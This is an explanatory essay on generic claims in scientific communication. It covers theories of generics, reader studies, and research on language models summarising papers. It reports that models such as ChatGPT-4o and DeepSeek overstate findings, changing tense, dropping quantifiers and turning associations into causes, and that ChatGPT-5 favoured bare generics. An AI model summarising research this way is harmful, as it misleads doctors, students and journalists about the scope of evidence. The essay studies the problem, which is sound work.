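# Do language models turn quantified scientific findings into unwarranted generic claims?

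## What separates a generic claim from a quantified finding?

A generic is a claim about a whole category that doesn't indicate how many members it covers, such as "tigers are striped" or "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Scientists often announce their results this way, although the results themselves are usually numbers from a sample of a certain size, followed for a certain time and measured against a comparison group. Large language models now summarise research for doctors, students and journalists, and they often write in generics too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts and found that most of the models tended to state results more broadly than the originals did. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what a generic means, which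 linguists and philosophers have argued about since the 1970s.

### One result in five wordings

A hypothetical trial tests morvanil, an invented migraine drug, on 240 adults aged 18 to 55. All have at least six migraine days a month and come from three hospital clinics in one country. They are randomly assigned, 120 to take 50 mg of morvanil a day and 120 to take a placebo. After 12 weeks, 72 people on morvanil (60%) have at least halved their monthly migraine days, compared with 48 people on placebo (40%). Here are five ways to report this result.

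1. "After 12 weeks, 60% of participants on morvanil had at least halved their monthly migraine days, compared with 40% on placebo."
2. "The study found that morvanil reduced migraine days in adults with frequent migraine."
3. "The study suggests that morvanil reduces migraine days."
4. "Morvanil reduces migraine days."
5. "People with migraine should take morvanil."

Even the opening version leaves out the ages, the clinics and the dose, but it keeps both rates, the comparison and the follow-up time. Its past tense ties the result to the people in the trial.

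The attributed version ("the study found that...") leaves out the percentages, the placebo group and the 12-week period. A reader can't tell from it that four in ten people on the drug missed the target, or that four in ten people on placebo reached it.

The version with "suggests" drops the past tense and no longer mentions adults with frequent migraine. It adds a hedge, a word that lowers the writer's commitment to the claim. But a hedge is a poor substitute for the missing numbers, because it doesn't show whether the doubt is about the size of the effect, who benefits, or whether there is an effect at all.

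The bare generic has neither the hedge nor the mention of a study. The recommendation goes beyond description. Supporting it requires facts about side effects, cost and rival treatments that the trial may not have collected. Peters and Chin-Yee count such advice as a broadening because researchers may have chosen not to give it when they lacked the evidence.

The developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan drew the same contrast in UC Santa Cruz (2019), between describing how the five-year-olds in one study behaved and describing "what 5-year-olds do". She was concerned about who the children are, because most studies in the field draw on white, middle-class families and the generic phrase hides that.

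### A generalization with no number in it

The usual test for a generic is that it cannot answer a "how many" question. "All ravens are black" and "most ravens are black" can answer "How many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* credits this observation to the linguist Greg Carlson. Grammar is a less useful guide because English has no word that marks a generic. "Tigers are striped", "a tiger is striped" and "the tiger is striped" are all generics, but the same three kinds of subject can also refer to particular animals, as in "tigers are on the front lawn". Replacing the subject with a wider category distinguishes the two readings. "Tigers are on the lawn" implies "animals are on the lawn", but "tigers are striped" does not imply "animals are striped".

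Research reports contain many sentences that have no quantifier but are about particular individuals. "Patients improved", for example, has no "all", "most" or "60% of", but it refers to the patients in the trial. Writers on science therefore include tense in their definition of generics. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) defines them as present-tense generalizations about entire categories, without quantifiers.

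A sentence can leave out more than one quantity. "Mice eat cheese", an example from Bowker's *A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication*, doesn't specify how many mice eat cheese or how often they do, and "all mice eat cheese" specifies only how many. "Morvanil reduces migraine days" leaves out at least the number of patients and the size of the reduction. Adding "by a third" supplies only the size. Peters and Chin-Yee look for the quantifier in the subject of the sentence, so the longer version is still a generic by their definition.

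A generic claim doesn't simply mean that most members of a group have a property, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, although over 80% of books are paperbacks, and inserting "usually" makes it true. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, even though every duck that lays eggs is female, so the first sentence fits no more ducks than the second.

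*Do Lions Have Manes?*, by Brandone, Cimpian and colleagues, asked 14 undergraduates and 14 children of about five paired questions. One question in each pair named a characteristic trait found in only one sex ("Do lions have manes?"), and the other named that sex ("Are lions boys?"). The researchers kept only the pairs where the participant knew which sex had the trait. A separate group of undergraduates estimated that the two sets of properties were about equally prevalent, at 54% and 50% on average. The adults answered "definitely yes" to 65% of the trait questions and 21% of the sex questions, and the children did so for 76% and 46%. The samples are tiny, but something other than prevalence has to explain the gap, since prevalence was about the same for both sets.

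Some of the stock examples of generics may be weaker than the literature supposes. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) surveyed people on these examples and found that they endorsed at least some of them less than linguists had assumed.

### The silent operator

Most linguists give generics the same three-part structure as sentences with "always" or "usually". Take "usually, if something is a raven, it is black". "Usually" is the operator. The restrictor, "something is a raven", picks out the cases under discussion, and the matrix clause, "it is black", gives what holds in those cases. In "ravens are black" nobody pronounces an operator, so linguists supply one and call it Gen:

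Gen x [x is a raven] [x is black]

"Ravens are black" can be read as "in general, for any x that is a raven, x is black". The dispute is over what "in general" means. A few philosophers, including David Liebesman, do without this operator and take "tigers have stripes" to ascribe a property directly to the kind. That view has difficulty with "cats lick themselves", which is about individual cats licking their own bodies, not the kind licking itself.

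The contents of the restrictor matter as much as the operator. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can mean that typhoons in general come from there or that the region regularly produces some, depending on whether the restrictor contains typhoons or the region. In the morvanil trial, nearly every limit on the finding belongs in the restrictor: adults of a certain age, with frequent migraine, taking 50 mg a day for 12 weeks. "Morvanil reduces migraine days" leaves the restrictor almost empty, and readers fill it with their own assumptions.

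A generic claim can be narrow. When a sample is not diverse, Bowker recommends keeping the generic but changing its subject from "people" to, for example, "White, middle-class people aged 30–46". Quantified claims can also be very broad, such as "most people with migraine benefit from morvanil". Counting generics is therefore only a rough measure of a claim's scope, meaning the people, conditions, doses, times and comparisons it is supposed to apply to.

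### What makes a generic true

Some accounts still define generics by prevalence but refine how it is measured. The linguist Ariel Cohen holds that a generic is true when a member of the kind is more likely than not to have the property, counting only members that have either the property or some alternative to it. For "ducks lay eggs", this means counting only ducks that have some way of producing offspring, and those ducks lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry the virus" is true by comparison, because a random mosquito is more likely to carry it than a random insect. Cohen also requires the probability to hold in every salient subgroup. This rules out "bees are sterile", which is true of most bees but not of queens.

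On Cohen's account, "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true because a mosquito is more likely than the average insect to carry the virus. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has objected that humans are more prone to autism than other mammals, yet "humans are autistic" is not a true generic. Leslie also imagines a boom in the flea population, with fleas carrying the virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes. If the boom were so large that a mosquito was no longer more likely than the average insect to carry the virus, the claim about mosquitoes would be false on Cohen's account, though people could still catch the virus from a mosquito.

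Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman replace the fixed cut-off with a threshold that neither speaker nor listener knows. In their model, a generic means that prevalence exceeds this threshold, and the listener interprets it using expectations about comparable kinds. For egg-laying, most animal kinds sit near 0% and some sit near 50%, so "robins lay eggs" moves the listener towards 50%, which is correct. For carrying West Nile virus, expected prevalence is so close to zero that even a small figure is informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the model's fit to people's judgments as remarkably good. If the model is right, what "morvanil reduces migraine days" conveys will depend on what the reader already expects of migraine drugs.

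Another family of accounts explains generics in terms of what is normal. "Dogs have four legs" is true because each dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it; the three-legged ones had an accident or a birth defect. This explains why it is reasonable to conclude, though not with certainty, that Fido has four legs. The approach has trouble with the generic about mosquitoes, since an uninfected mosquito is not abnormal. Some defenders say that "ducks lay eggs" is tacitly about female ducks, but they must then explain why the same restriction does not make "ducks are female" true. Drug trials are also a problem for this approach, because 40% of the people on morvanil missed the target and nothing marks them as abnormal patients.

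According to the generics-as-default view in psychology, generics express people's basic way of generalising, and quantified statements take extra mental work. Children understand by about 30 months that generics tolerate exceptions. Adults tend to accept "all ducks lay eggs" although they know about male ducks. Both adults and preschoolers often remember quantified statements as generics, but not the reverse. Leslie adds that people accept a generic even when few members of the kind have the property, if the property is characteristic of the kind or dangerous. They may reject "books are paperbacks" because the exceptions have a positive feature of their own, hard covers.

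Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues challenge this view in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*. They gather evidence that effects once thought unique to generics are weaker than claimed, or also appear with "most" and "many". They also cite work arguing that children acquire many other expressions in a similar way.

Danger also matters less than was thought. Mirabile and colleagues showed 329 people grids of fictional island animals, some with a harmless trait and some with a threatening one, and asked whether generics about them were assertable. Making a trait dangerous raised the ratings about as much as an extra three or four percentage points of prevalence would. At low prevalence, generics about dangerous traits were still not rated in the positive half of the scale, so danger alone does not explain why people accept the generic about mosquitoes. A second experiment, with 289 people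 and written descriptions instead of pictures, found an effect of similar size.

None of these theories started from scientific papers, and Lemeire argues in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* that generics in such papers can have other meanings. The studies in "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compared the average estimate in a sample of Americans with the true level, so the title reports a population average. It does not mean that any given American probably overestimates mobility. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass", from theoretical physics, is about all sound waves.

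Lemeire also rejects the philosopher Bernhard Nickel's proposal that a generic means only that an explanatory mechanism is at work in some members of the kind. If that were right, "infants distinguish between leaders and bullies" could be true even if hardly any infants did so. Lemeire's own theory is that "Ks are F" presents F as one of the properties that make K a useful category for the discipline concerned, so its implications vary by discipline. This may suit specialists, but outsiders have to guess what the claim implies.

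If the generic claim about morvanil means that people on the drug did better as a group than people on placebo, the trial supports it, at least for patients like these. The trial also supports it if it means that the drug helps some patients. But the trial doesn't show that the drug helps most people who take it. Although 60% improved on the drug, 40% improved on placebo, a difference of 20 people in every 100, and nobody can tell which of the 72 people who improved on the drug did so because of it. The researchers could therefore defend the claim on one reading while their readers understand it another way.

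### Four changes that look like one

A summary that turns a quantified finding into a generic often makes other changes on the way. Each row below alters one thing.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier lost | Most patients on morvanil have fewer migraines | Patients on morvanil have fewer migraines |
| Tense changed | Patients on morvanil had fewer migraines | Patients on morvanil have fewer migraines |
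| Hedge lost | Patients on morvanil might have fewer migraines | Patients on morvanil have fewer migraines |
| Correlation becomes cause | Patients on morvanil have fewer migraines | Morvanil prevents migraines |

Tense arguably matters because a past-tense result refers to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to the present day. Peters and Chin-Yee reproduce one summary in which the model DeepSeek changed the tense but still described a correlation. The original paper reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of obesity-related cancer, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated".

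Hedges complicate classification somewhat. Peters and colleagues separate sentences with "might" or "the study suggests that" from bare generics, and note that earlier work called them "hedged generics". The label affects how many generics are counted, because a summary can use cautious wording and still state its finding about a whole category. Attribution is different from hedging, since "the study found that" names a source without expressing doubt.

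The move from correlation to cause is the easiest to miss. Another paper in the same set reported that, among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's version, each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee correctly list this as a shift from past to present tense, but it also turns an association into an effect. Women with healthier habits may differ from other women in income, medical care and other respects that could explain the lower risk.

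Their coding has no separate category for conclusions that present an association as a cause. They code a conclusion as "generalized" if it is generic, in the present tense or a recommendation, and as "restricted" if it is quantified, in the past tense and descriptive. A sentence such as "each extra healthy habit lowered the risk for the women in the study" makes a causal claim but could still be coded as restricted.

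Causal language can be justified, though. The morvanil trial assigned the drug at random, so its design supports the word "reduced". Bowker imagines an experiment in which half of a group gives up red meat and then has less bowel cancer than the other half. A report could give only the two rates, but people run such experiments to learn about causes. "Giving up red meat reduces the risk of bowel cancer" expresses what they wanted to know, even when nobody can yet describe the mechanism. Bowker's argument supports the causal verb, but it does not by itself establish how far the claim extends beyond the original group.

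Restating a quantified finding as "X causes Y" can change several things at once. Going from "72 of 120 participants on morvanil had at least halved their migraine days" to "morvanil prevents migraines" removes the numbers, changes the tense, adds a causal claim and replaces "halved" with the stronger "prevents".

### Models, temperature and odds

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To produce a summary, the software gives the model the article and an instruction, picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current models first write out some intermediate reasoning in the same way. A single token choice among hundreds determines whether the summary has "reduced" or "reduces", and the procedure itself doesn't require the model to check the study's limits before writing the conclusion.

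Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. If the model gives "reduces" a 60% chance and "reduced" 40% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 64 to 36 at 0.7, and at 0 the software always picks "reduces". A low temperature favours the word that was already more likely, which may not be the careful one. Users of chatbot websites often cannot change the setting. Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT is commonly assumed to run at 0.7, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

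Developers also adjust models after the initial training on text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters prefer confident and widely applicable statements, the language model may learn to produce them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as a possible cause of broad summaries but did not test it.

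Their main results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happens divided by the number where it doesn't. In the morvanil trial, the odds of improving were 72 to 48 on the drug, or 1.5, and 48 to 72 on placebo, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. But 60% of patients improved on the drug and 40% on placebo, so patients on the drug were 1.5 times as likely to improve, and "2.25 times as likely to improve" would be wrong.

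An odds ratio differs more from a ratio of percentages when the percentages are further apart. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, compared with 65 of the 100 summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote when simply asked to summarize them. The summaries had 3.25 times as many generalized conclusions, but the odds ratio is about 7.4. The paper also describes generalized conclusions as "76% less likely" at temperature 0 than at 0.7, where the 76% is a fall in odds. If 70% of summaries had such conclusions at the higher setting, the odds would drop from 2.33 to 0.56, and the percentage would drop to 36%, about half of what it was.

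## What do readers take a generic finding to mean?

Someone who reads "morvanil reduces migraine days" could take it to be about a few patients, most patients or the average patient. Psychologists first studied how people interpret such statements using examples about invented animals, because nobody has prior beliefs about those. Later studies used journal titles, news headlines and research conclusions, and the effects were much smaller.

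### Purple feathers

Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman published the best-known experiments in 2010. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes their method. Each participant did one of two tasks. Some read a generic, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers. Others read a percentage, such as "30% of lorches have purple feathers", and judged whether the generic was true or false. The percentages were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

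People who read the generic estimated the figure at about 95% on average. People who judged whether it was true often accepted it at 10% or 30%, and their average score was about 70%. A person's score is the average of the percentages at which they answered "true", not a cut-off. Someone who accepted the generic at all five levels would score 50%, and someone who accepted it only at 50%, 70% and 90% would score 70%.

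We should expect some gap between the tasks for any vague claim, since a listener who hears that a claim is true will usually guess a figure above the minimum that would make it true. The researchers therefore ran the same tasks with "most", as in "most morseths have silver fur", and the scores on the two tasks were about equal. The gap therefore seemed specific to generics. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) illustrate it with "parrots carry psittacosis". A listener would reasonably assume that most parrots have the disease, though the sentence can be true when few do.

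This asymmetry could inflate a claim as people pass it on. Suppose a doctor learns that a drug helps 30% of patients, considers "the drug helps patients" an acceptable summary, and tells a colleague that. The colleague, who never saw the figure, concludes that the drug helps nearly everyone. If the colleague then writes "nearly all patients benefit", 30% has become something like 95%, and neither of them has made an obvious mistake. The inflation happens only when a listener guesses the missing number. Repeating the generic doesn't inflate the claim further, because each new listener starts from the same sentence. Nobody in the experiments passed a claim on, and different people did the two tasks, so this chain is an inference from their separate answers.

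Memory could have a similar effect, since people often remember quantified statements as generics. Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues (2015) give the example of "all bees have five eyes". Losing "all" doesn't make a claim broader, but losing "some" or "30% of" would.

Cella and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 665 participants to test whether the asymmetry also holds for groups of people. The first repeated the animal experiment with 112 American adults and added a 100% level. The original had stopped at 90%, so its researchers had to assign a score of 100 to anyone who rejected every statement. The later studies compared invented animals with invented groups of people. The asymmetry was about the same size for both, and it appeared for dangerous and neutral traits alike. A difference had been plausible in either direction. People accept stereotypes such as "boys don't cry"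 on little evidence, which would have widened the gap for groups of people, but they may also expect more variety among girls than among skunks, which would have lowered their estimates and narrowed it.

Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz propose one of the two main explanations, that people confuse how typical a trait seems of a group with how common it is. The other is Tessler and Goodman's threshold model, in which listeners assume a trait must be common for a generic to be true, unless they know something that points to a lower threshold. The explanations make opposite predictions about dangerous traits. Van Rooij and Schulz expect people to give higher estimates of how common these traits are because they seem highly typical of a group, while Tessler and Goodman expect lower estimates because dangerous traits are usually rare.

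One experiment that Neufeld and colleagues review favours Tessler and Goodman's account. Children and adults heard either that "glippets love to play with fire" or that "glippets love to play with toys". Those who heard about fire were less inclined to expect a new glippet to share the trait. But the result is hard to interpret because, as Cella and colleagues point out, most people would expect any creature to prefer toys to fire.

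If Tessler and Goodman are right, readers of "morvanil reduces migraine days" should estimate that the drug works for well under 95% of patients, because they know that drugs seldom work for everyone.

### Do quantified claims mislead in the same way?

Adding a quantifier to a generic sentence doesn't guarantee that people will take the quantifier literally. Neufeld and colleagues discuss experiments by Sarah-Jane Leslie and others in which adults judged false statements beginning with "all". Participants accepted 78% of statements like "all tigers have stripes", which have rare exceptions, and 51% of those like "all ducks lay eggs", which are false of every male. They accepted only 13% of those like "all books are paperbacks", where the generic "books are paperbacks" also sounds false. Leslie's team concluded that people accept a false "all" statement because they judge the generic instead.

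Asking participants beforehand whether male ducks lay eggs cut acceptance of statements like "all ducks lay eggs" from 51% to 19%. In another version, the researchers mentioned that there are 431 million ducks in the world, to make people think of every single duck, and acceptance was 30%. The linguist Dimitra Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues think the way people ordinarily use "all" may explain the remaining acceptance. People use the word loosely to mean "very many", and they silently narrow its range. After "there was rhubarb in the pie", "everyone developed a rash" refers only to the people who ate the pie. Leslie's team tested such explanations one at a time and never ruled out a combination of them. Since a simple reminder removed more than half of the errors, these results are weak evidence that people can't help thinking in generics.

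Neufeld and colleagues object more broadly that "most" and "many" can have the same effects as generics. In a 2021 study by Elena Hoicka and colleagues, children and adults heard one of two statements about an invented group of people: "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" or "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Both versions led them to expect that a new Zarpie would sleep in a tall tree. Neither made them more likely to think that a Zarpie child raised elsewhere would still do so, a belief that would have suggested they saw the habit as part of a Zarpie's nature.

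In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) defend the view that generics about social groups have effects of their own. In the experiments they cite, children who heard "Zarpies love to eat flowers" were more likely to think the habit was inborn than children who heard "this Zarpie loves to eat flowers". This happened even when the generics included an outside cause, for example that Zarpies have striped hair because other people teach them to paint it. Rhodes and colleagues add that belief in a group's hidden nature has several components, so a study that finds no effect on one of them can't settle whether generics have an effect.

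But comparing a generic with a statement about "this Zarpie" cannot show whether the generic has a different effect from "most Zarpies", and the philosopher Jennifer Saul has criticised many of these studies for this reason. The evidence for a special effect is also strongest in young children, rather than in the adults who read research summaries.

Hoicka's result does not contradict the asymmetry, because the study did not test how much evidence people need before they accept a sentence. The 2010 experiments did test this, and they found a difference between generics and "most". Hoicka's result does show that the choice of quantifier matters. "Most patients improved" may raise a reader's hopes as much as "patients improve" does, so a summary that replaces one with the other might do little damage. Replacing "some patients" or "30% of patients" with a generic could mislead readers more.

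### Journal titles and health headlines

In 2019, Jasmine DeJesus, Maureen Callanan and colleagues tested how readers react to generics in psychology papers, after finding generics in almost nine in ten of the papers they checked. They took generic statements from journal articles, such as "group discussion improves lie detection", and rewrote them in the past tense ("improved") or with a qualifier ("some group discussion improved"). Across Studies 2 to 4, 1,578 participants who were not professional researchers judged how important, general and conclusive the findings were.

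Overall, readers rated the generic versions as more important and more generalizable. In *how scientists communicate*, a plain-language summary of the work in TheScienceBreaker, three of the researchers stress that the cues were as small as the difference between "are less sensitive" and "were less sensitive".

That emphasis is a little misleading about tense. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) found no difference in perceived importance between generics and past-tense versions in Studies 3a to 3d. They found a difference again in Study 4a, where readers saw two versions of the same summary and had to choose the more important one, but people don't normally read two versions of a summary side by side. Readers did respond more to titles that combined several cues, such as a past-tense verb and "under certain circumstances". Peters and colleagues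 note that introducing a generic with "demonstrates that" often left it sounding at least as strong as it did alone, while "suggests that" tended to weaken it.

Clelland and Haigh carried out their own experiment on 18 real news headlines about health research. They recruited 101 adults online, who each saw six headlines as generics ("Plasma therapy helps critically ill Covid-19 patients"), six in the past tense ("helped") and six with "some" ("helps some critically ill Covid-19 patients"). The participants rated the importance of each finding and how likely it was to extend to people from diverse backgrounds. They also guessed the sample size, choosing from seven bands, and the percentage of such patients who would benefit. These were the averages:

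| Judgment | Generic | Past tense | With "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (0 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.54 | 5.27 |
| Extends to diverse backgrounds (0 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
| Sample size (band 1 to 7) | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Patients who would benefit | 54.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

Changing the tense made no significant difference to any of the four. Adding "some" lowered importance, sample size and the share of patients by small but statistically significant amounts, and made no clear difference to diversity. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want to convey the limits of a finding must state those limits explicitly and can't rely on the past tense "helped". Their study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small effect of tense.

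The percentages in the bottom row are more surprising than the differences between columns. Readers of a generic headline guessed that 54% of patients would benefit, far below the 95% for purple feathers. As Tessler and Goodman's model predicts, people seem to use what they know about treatments. We therefore can't assume that people read generics about medicine as near-universal just because they read generics about imaginary animals that way. The doctor's colleague in the example above would probably guess closer to half, which is still too high if the true figure is 30%.

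Even a good guess could mislead. A reader who guessed that 54% of patients improve on morvanil would be nearly right, but might well miss that 40% improved on placebo. Writing "some patients" or "most patients" wouldn't help, because neither phrase compares the drug with placebo.

### Laypeople, scientists and two chatbots

Writers and readers of scientific papers may understand generics differently. Peters and colleagues compared 192 laypeople, who had at most a bachelor's degree, with 240 experts, who had postgraduate or professional degrees. Of the experts, 136 were in psychology and 65 in biomedicine. The survey contained 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, half from each field. Each participant saw six as bare generics ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge ("might" in two and "the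 study suggests that" in four).

Participants rated each conclusion on three five-point scales. The generalizability scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The credibility and impact scales ran from "not at all" to "extremely", with impact measuring whether participants would read more about the finding, share it or use it.

The researchers also gave the survey to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 fifty times each, through the public websites with memory switched off, and treated every run as one participant. But fifty runs of a model are not much like fifty people, because they show only how much one system's answers vary. A narrow margin of error around that system's average is not evidence about other models. The ratings show how a model responds when someone asks it to judge a claim and, as Peters and colleagues accept, are not evidence of beliefs.

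Across all raters, including the models, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for generalizability, and hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower. For credibility, past-tense conclusions scored only 0.05 points higher than generics, and hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower. Both scored a little lower than generics for impact.

The differences between groups were larger. The middle columns below show how far each group's ratings were from laypeople's, and asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant. The last column estimates how each group's generalizability rating changed when a conclusion went from generic to past tense. These figures are approximate because they combine the published coefficients with the group sizes.

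| Group | Generalizability compared with laypeople | Credibility compared with laypeople | Change in generalizability, generic to past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (192) | – | – | −0.2 |
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.7 |
| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.5 |
| Other scientists (20) | −0.23* | −0.12* | −0.7 |
| Other experts (19) | +0.04* | 0.00* | −0.2 |
| ChatGPT-5 (50 runs) | +0.25 | +1.05 | 0.0 |
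| DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 runs) | +0.53 | +0.69 | 0.0 |

Laypeople rated the conclusions as more widely applicable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. Peters and colleagues had wrongly predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. The gap was widest for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated one point higher than laypeople did on a five-point scale. Both models also rated impact higher than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.55 points and DeepSeek by 0.42.

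Laypeople's generalizability ratings fell by about 0.2 points when conclusions changed from generic to past tense, while ChatGPT-5's and DeepSeek's hardly changed. The paper reports that the models' ratings "increased" compared with laypeople's, but neither model clearly rated past-tense conclusions as more general than generics. The +0.20 reported for ChatGPT-5 is an interaction, meaning the difference between its change and laypeople's. Hedges like "might" and "suggests" did lower the models' ratings, by about as much as they lowered laypeople's.

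The results for experts have a similar problem. Peters and colleagues present the gaps in the middle columns as differences on generics alone. Yet their simpler analysis, which assumes that wording affects every group equally, gives nearly identical figures. That would be unlikely if the gaps were for generics alone, because psychologists reacted much more strongly to wording than laypeople did. The match suggests that the figures are averages over all three wordings.

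If the reported gaps are averages across generic, past-tense and hedged conclusions, the psychologists were only about 0.1 points more cautious than laypeople about generics. Their average gap was 0.32 points, but the gap was 0.49 points larger for past-tense conclusions than for generics, and 0.17 points larger for hedged ones. The same calculation puts biomedical researchers nearly 0.4 points below laypeople on generics, ChatGPT-5 about 0.2 above and DeepSeek about 0.4 above.

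Scientists treated "statins reduce" and "statins reduced" differently, which counts against the idea that they read generics as having unspoken limits that everyone in the field knows. Peters and colleagues prefer the explanation that experts are more vigilant about overgeneralization in their own fields and so rate generics lower. That may be right for biomedical researchers, but psychologists may differ from laypeople mainly in reading a past-tense verb as a report on the people in the study. Laypeople seem to read "improved" as nearly as general as "improves", so Peters and colleagues rightly warn that telling authors to use the past tense may not protect the public from overgeneralizing.

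Laypeople in Peters and colleagues' survey gave past-tense conclusions slightly lower ratings, whereas Clelland and Haigh's readers made no distinction. Peters and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they included experts, but the estimate for laypeople alone is still about −0.2. The two surveys had almost the same layout, so the difference may come from their questions. One end of Peters and colleagues' scale was "only to the people studied", which is what a past-tense verb suggests, while Clelland and Haigh asked what percentage of patients would benefit.

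The survey had no correct answers, so these results don't show who was right about the conclusions. Some of the 18 items also don't fit the scale well. One is about a vaccine for children aged 2 to 71 months, which could hardly apply to "all people". Another, that "parental phubbing happens when parents ignore their children due to excessive smartphone use", is close to a definition. But a high rating is reasonable for the effect of statins, which is well established. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. Peters and colleagues allow that the models' wider exposure to the literature may sometimes warrant a higher rating, but point out that many studies that found no effect are never published.

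They also did not ask how familiar participants were with each finding. A supplementary analysis suggests that subject matter affected the ratings. Psychologists gave generics from psychology an average generalizability rating of 3.01 and those from biomedicine 3.34. Biomedical researchers also rated the psychology generics lower, at 2.83 compared with 3.02. Psychology's well-known replication failures could have made both groups wary of the field.

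### Which wording would people choose?

At the end of the survey, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. The options were "XYZ is an effective treatment", the same claim preceded by "this study suggests that", and versions with "is" changed to "might be" or "was".

Among people, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the bare generic. These are shares of the 345 people who gave an answer, according to the supplement to Peters and colleagues. Another 87 had no idea, so about half the whole sample chose "this study suggests". Laypeople and experts differed little.

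ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of its 50 runs (52%) and "this study suggests" in the other 24. Only 19 of 345 people (about 6%) picked the bare generic. In its explanations, ChatGPT-5 called the generic confident and "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's, with "this study suggests" in 28 runs, the past tense in 20 and the generic in two. DeepSeek gave high generalizability ratings but rarely chose the generic, which is a reason to be careful about using a model's ratings to explain how it writes.

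People who liked "this study suggests" often described it as balancing confidence and caution. One complained that a claim with "might" "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Some respondents also criticized the past tense, and one thought it could imply that a treatment "used to be effective but now it is not".

People liked "this study suggests", which seems to conflict with the main survey, where hedged conclusions were rated less credible. But those ratings combined "this study suggests" with "might", which people disliked. A wording can also be a fair way to report a single study because it makes the claim sound less certain. None of the four options included a number, so we can't tell from the survey whether people would have preferred one that did.

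## How often do scientists state their own findings as generics?

Few people in that survey chose the bare generic, but psychologists seem to use generics much more often when the findings are their own. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues checked 1,149 articles published in 11 psychology journals in 2015 and 2016, and 89% had at least one generic about the study's results. The contrast is partly due to how generics were counted, because the 89% includes sentences that begin with phrases like "this study suggests that", the wording most people in the survey preferred.

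### Counting sentences in psychology

The researchers read each article's title, abstract and highlights (a summary of a few bullet points or sentences that many journals ask for). They looked for sentences that stated the study's own results as claims about a whole category. One example in TheScienceBreaker is "Whites and Blacks disagree about how well Whites understand racial experiences." A sentence saying that the White and Black participants disagreed would not have counted. A hedged claim such as "people with dysphoria may be less sensitive to positive information" would have counted.

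Generics were more common in shorter formats. On average, 16% of codable sentences in abstracts were generic, compared with 40% in highlights. TheScienceBreaker also gives a figure of 87%, but labels it "abstracts" again, so it probably refers to titles.

These sentence rates make the 89% less dramatic. If an abstract has eight codable sentences, each with an independent 16% chance of being generic, the chance that none is generic is 0.84⁸, or about 25%, so about 75% of such abstracts would have at least one. Adding three highlights with a 40% chance each would raise the share to about 95%. Real sentences aren't independent, because some authors habitually write generics and others avoid them, but nearly all articles can still contain a generic even when most of their sentences don't. An article also counts if it gives exact percentages in one sentence and a generic in the next.

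A generic can correctly report a population average, as Lemeire argues, so the count doesn't show that the generics were wrong either. The argument that many were too broad relies on other findings. The researchers found no association between generics and sample size. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings* (2019), 73% of articles didn't mention participants' race or ethnicity, 79% didn't mention income and 74% didn't mention language background. Articles that did describe participants' race were less likely to contain generics.

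Sample size is a weak test of whether a claim is too broad. A larger sample makes a fluke less likely, but 2,000 students at one university are hardly a better guide to retired farmers than 200 are. Twenty people may be plenty for an experiment on colour vision but far too few for a survey of political attitudes, so combining subfields could hide any link between sample size and cautious wording within each one. The missing demographic details are more worrying, because without them readers can't work out the limits that the generic leaves out.

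### Medicine, philosophy and child development

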